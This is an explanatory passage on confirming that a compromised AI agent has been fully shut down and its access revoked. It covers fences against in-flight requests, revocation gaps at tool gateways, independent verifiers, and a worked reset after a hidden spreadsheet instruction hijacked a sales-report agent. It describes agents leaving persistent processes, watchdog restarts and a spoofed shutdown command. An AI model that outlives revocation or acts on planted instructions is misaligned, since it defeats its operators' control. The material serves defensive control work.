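Retiring the authority doesn't block a request that is already on its way. If the agent asked for a second machine just before noon, the request could reach the cloud company after the retirement but before the fence is in place. Each service therefore records the fence in its own ordered log. Any effect the service accepted before the fence needs a receipt, and the service refuses any later attempt. Since each service relies only on the order of entries in its own log, the companies don't need synchronised clocks.

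Messages in transit can make two honest reports misleading. One company reports that it has nothing left to send, just after sending its last message. Another reports that it has received nothing, just before the message arrives. To catch this, Zhu and Wang give each message a unique ID and require three lists to match:

IDs sent before the retirement = IDs on the fixed list = IDs with a final outcome

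A message can end up accepted by a system on the list, refused by a fence, or expired under a deadline that the service enforces. Comparing message totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

For shared work, the method records each set of authorities that would be enough on its own. If the sets are {A} and {B}, the work can continue after A is retired, but it must first switch from A to B in a single step, with the same task and no wider permissions. If the only set is {A, B}, the work can't continue without A. VERA's rule doesn't cover this second case.

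A positive result means that the retired authority can't cause any new effect at the listed systems, but some programs may still be running and earlier effects may remain. For example, the shop's web server could keep running behind a fence, and it would still be a leftover. The operator therefore also needs an inventory.

### Why a timeout doesn't count as success

Zhu and Wang's check has three possible verdicts, which they call quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate. For a reset, they correspond to:

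- Complete: every system on the list has supplied the required evidence, every fence is in place and every message has a final outcome.
- Not complete: there is evidence of a specific problem, such as a queued message that a worker can still act on.
- Cannot be determined: nobody has found a specific problem, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

A known problem means the reset is incomplete, even if other evidence is missing. For example, if the permanent key still works, the operator can conclude that the reset is incomplete without waiting for the payment company to reply.

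Waiting can't make up for missing evidence that a reset is complete. Suppose the payment company doesn't show pending webhook deliveries and offers no way to block them. The operator can't tell whether nothing is pending or a delayed delivery is still due, so any check that returns "complete" in the first case will also wrongly return it in the second. Waiting an hour without receiving a delivery doesn't settle the question, because one may be due in two hours.

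When a service enforces a token's expiry time, the passing of that time is good evidence that the token no longer works. The cloud company will refuse the 11:40 token after 12:40, whatever any leftover program does. The agent's own claim to have stopped isn't evidence, and neither is a script running out of retries.

The drawback is that the verdict can stay open forever if a service never provides evidence. An operator may reasonably accept that risk, but should still record the item as undetermined, because nobody has a reason to keep checking an item marked "complete".

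### What the 17 test cases found

Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases. Seven of these tested whether an effect could still occur after cancellation. In each, a separate worker process scheduled an effect, the test program cancelled the work, and the worker confirmed the cancellation but tried to carry out the effect anyway.

| What the test did after the worker scheduled the effect | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
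|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also retired the authority, but without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority and added a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Did the same, then restarted the record system or used a process with an out-of-date copy of the record | 2 | Rejected in both |

The worker scheduled the same kind of effect each time, so the difference came from the fence. Retiring the authority blocked new permissions but did not stop work that already had permission.

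In two of the other cases, evidence was missing, and the program correctly returned "cannot be determined". In another two, there was known unfinished work or a known message in transit, and it returned "not complete". It let one shared task continue after switching to authority B, and refused another that needed both A and B but presented only B. The last four cases tested the record-keeping. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

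All of this ran in a local simulation that used no cloud accounts, network requests or real credentials and recorded effects only as harmless entries. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and the expected results, so the perfect score shows that their software follows its own rules, not that AWS or a payment company would behave the same way.

Zhu and Wang's proof also assumes that the list of systems is complete. If the agent opened an account that nobody listed, the check could return "complete" while the account stayed open. Searching the logs can help fill in the list.

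Even for a system on the list, the evidence may be hard to get. For a queue or a scheduled trigger, Zhu and Wang want a fence against new messages, a log without gaps and a final outcome for each accepted message. For a credential issuer, they also want evidence about derived credentials. Most services don't promise to cancel those, so an operator applying this standard strictly would probably have to leave many outside services undetermined.

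### When a service confirms a revocation too early

Even a service that does send a confirmation may send it before the revocation has taken effect everywhere. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this with tool gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing on its tool calls. (Liu and Yu also worked on VERA.) Each gateway keeps a copy of the agent's permission, so a revocation has to reach all of them. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

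1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks and stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls and confirms this.
6. No forbidden effect happens during a set observation period.

The main test used 16 machines on Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent "session revoked" messages through the Shared Signals Framework to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then used a firewall rule to cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, leaving everything else connected.

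That receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, but its four gateways let through every call assigned to them (112 of the 225 in total). Each of those 112 calls created a file or a database row. This happened in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a fresh set of machines. The gateways refused every call when the link worked, both before the fault and after its repair.

The proportion is almost exactly half because of how the test was designed, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. The test is good evidence that a revocation can be acknowledged and stored but have no effect at some gateways. Keycloak may not resend the message automatically, because it treats an acknowledged message as delivered. A missing confirmation from a gateway should therefore trigger a repair.

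Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent on ten file and database tasks, twice each. They revoked its session after its first tool call. With the link working, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the link cut, it made 344 more calls, all of which got through, and 145 changes followed. These figures aren't failure rates, because an agent may give up early after a refusal. The test used only one model, GPT-4.1 mini, which rarely completed its tasks, though an agent can cause damage without finishing a task.

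The researchers built a monitor that combines the gateways' confirmations with separate checks of the files and database. They compared it with simpler rules on eight invented cases, only one of which was a complete reset. A rule that relied on the stored message wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway wrongly passed five, because it didn't check for effects. The monitor classified all eight correctly, but the researchers had designed the cases themselves.

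The monitor also has a "violated" verdict for a forbidden call or effect that got through. This verdict stands even if a confirmation arrives later, which is sensible because the operator still has to deal with the effect. The "complete" verdict covers only the listed gateways, the chosen calls and the observation period. The quiet period counts toward it only because every gateway has also confirmed that it is refusing calls.

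### A separate verifier

Lu pairs coordinated shutdown with an independent verifier, which then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. Without this separation, a shutdown program with an incomplete list of what to remove would miss the same items when checking its own work and report success.

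Lu notes that checking can be much easier than doing the agent's task. For example, a simple program can check whether a web server is running without knowing how to build a sales report. But the program confirms only the conditions it checks, and the operator has to run it again if the settings later change. In an emergency, the operator should shut down first and verify afterwards. Lu presents this as a design and doesn't report testing it.

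The order of the shutdown matters too. Suppose the shop's rented machine runs a watchdog, a program that starts a replacement agent when the old one's regular signal stops. Lu would disable the watchdog's task before stopping the agent. If the operator doesn't know about the watchdog, a fence can still block any of the replacement's actions that rely on the old session's authority.

The operator also needs to control who can order a reset. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. The reset command should go through a system that the agent can't change and that checks the identity of the person giving the command.

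### Resetting the sales-report agent

Suppose that at noon the operator discovers the hidden line from the supplier's spreadsheet. The manager wants to keep the reports already in the bucket, but the shop will stop the nightly job until a colleague writes a safe replacement. The rented machine runs the watchdog and the backup program found in the log search.

1. Preserve evidence. Copy the transcript, the job's saved instruction and the cloud logs to storage that no agent can reach. Rerunning the agent later is a poor substitute, since participants at the NIST workshop noted, according to ExecutiveGov, that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. If customer data is leaving the machine, cut its network connection before copying anything.
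2. Block new work. Make the harness refuse new sessions and tool calls under agent-0417. Remove the permissions of the agent's role to create keys, rent machines or take on other roles.
3. Disable triggers. Delete the 02:00 entry and the watchdog's restart rule, then use the owner's login to delete the webhook.
4. Revoke access. Refuse the role's old sessions, delete the 11:50 key and block any sessions obtained with it. Take away the permissions of the machine's role, and refuse existing sessions of the backup role.
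5. Stop processes. End the agent and the web server, wait for any tool calls still running elsewhere, and shut down the rented machine.
6. Delete or hand over. Delete the machine and its disks, and destroy the sandbox. Give the bucket to the manager, with new access rules.
7. Test each item. Then search the logs again for anything that appeared during the first six steps.

To test the old key, the operator can keep a copy in a secure place and use it to make a harmless request that worked before the revocation. The request should now fail with the old key but still work with a valid one. If it fails with both, the cause may be a network fault, and the operator can't tell from the test whether the revocation worked. The operator should repeat the test once the change has had time to spread, then destroy the copy.

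The voluntary US practices published in October also suggest canaries, according to The Vanguard USA. Canaries are traps that alert the operator when an agent reaches something outside its limits. The shop could leave a fake key in the project folder and set an alert for its use. An alert would show that something is still active, but something could also be active without triggering one.

The operator should also test the next agent session, because an old instruction may survive in a file or note. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed research on agents that reuse their own past work. They point out that one successful route proves that an attack works, but a recovery has to cover every relevant place where the old influence could become active again. They found little evidence about what happens after such agents resume work. The shop should therefore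 check the text loaded into the new session for the hidden line, and check again after several sessions in case an agent has copied it from one note to another.

Suppose the tests at 13:00 give these results:

| Item | Evidence at 13:00 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Background web server | The process has gone, and connections to its port fail | Complete |
| 02:00 scheduled job | No scheduler lists it, and no run is in progress | Complete |
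| Token from 11:40 | The cloud company refuses it, and it expired at 12:40 | Complete |
| Permanent key from 11:50 | The cloud company refuses it, and the logs show that nobody used it to obtain other access | Complete |
| Virtual machine | The cloud company lists it as deleted, with no replacement or remaining disks | Complete |
| Snapshot copied at 12:12 | It is still listed in another region | Not complete |
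| Storage bucket | The old role and key can't open it, and the manager has agreed to own it | Complete, because a named person has kept it |
| Webhook | It no longer appears in the account, but the payment company doesn't show whether deliveries are still waiting | Cannot be determined |

The reset as a whole is not complete, because the snapshot still exists. The operator can delete the snapshot and confirm that it is gone, but the verdict then becomes "cannot be determined" because webhook deliveries may still be waiting. With the web server off, a late delivery should fail, as long as the shop keeps control of the server's internet address. The operator can't rule out waiting deliveries just because none arrive for a week, but could do so with a delivery log that shows none pending or the payment company's confirmation that deleting a webhook cancels them.
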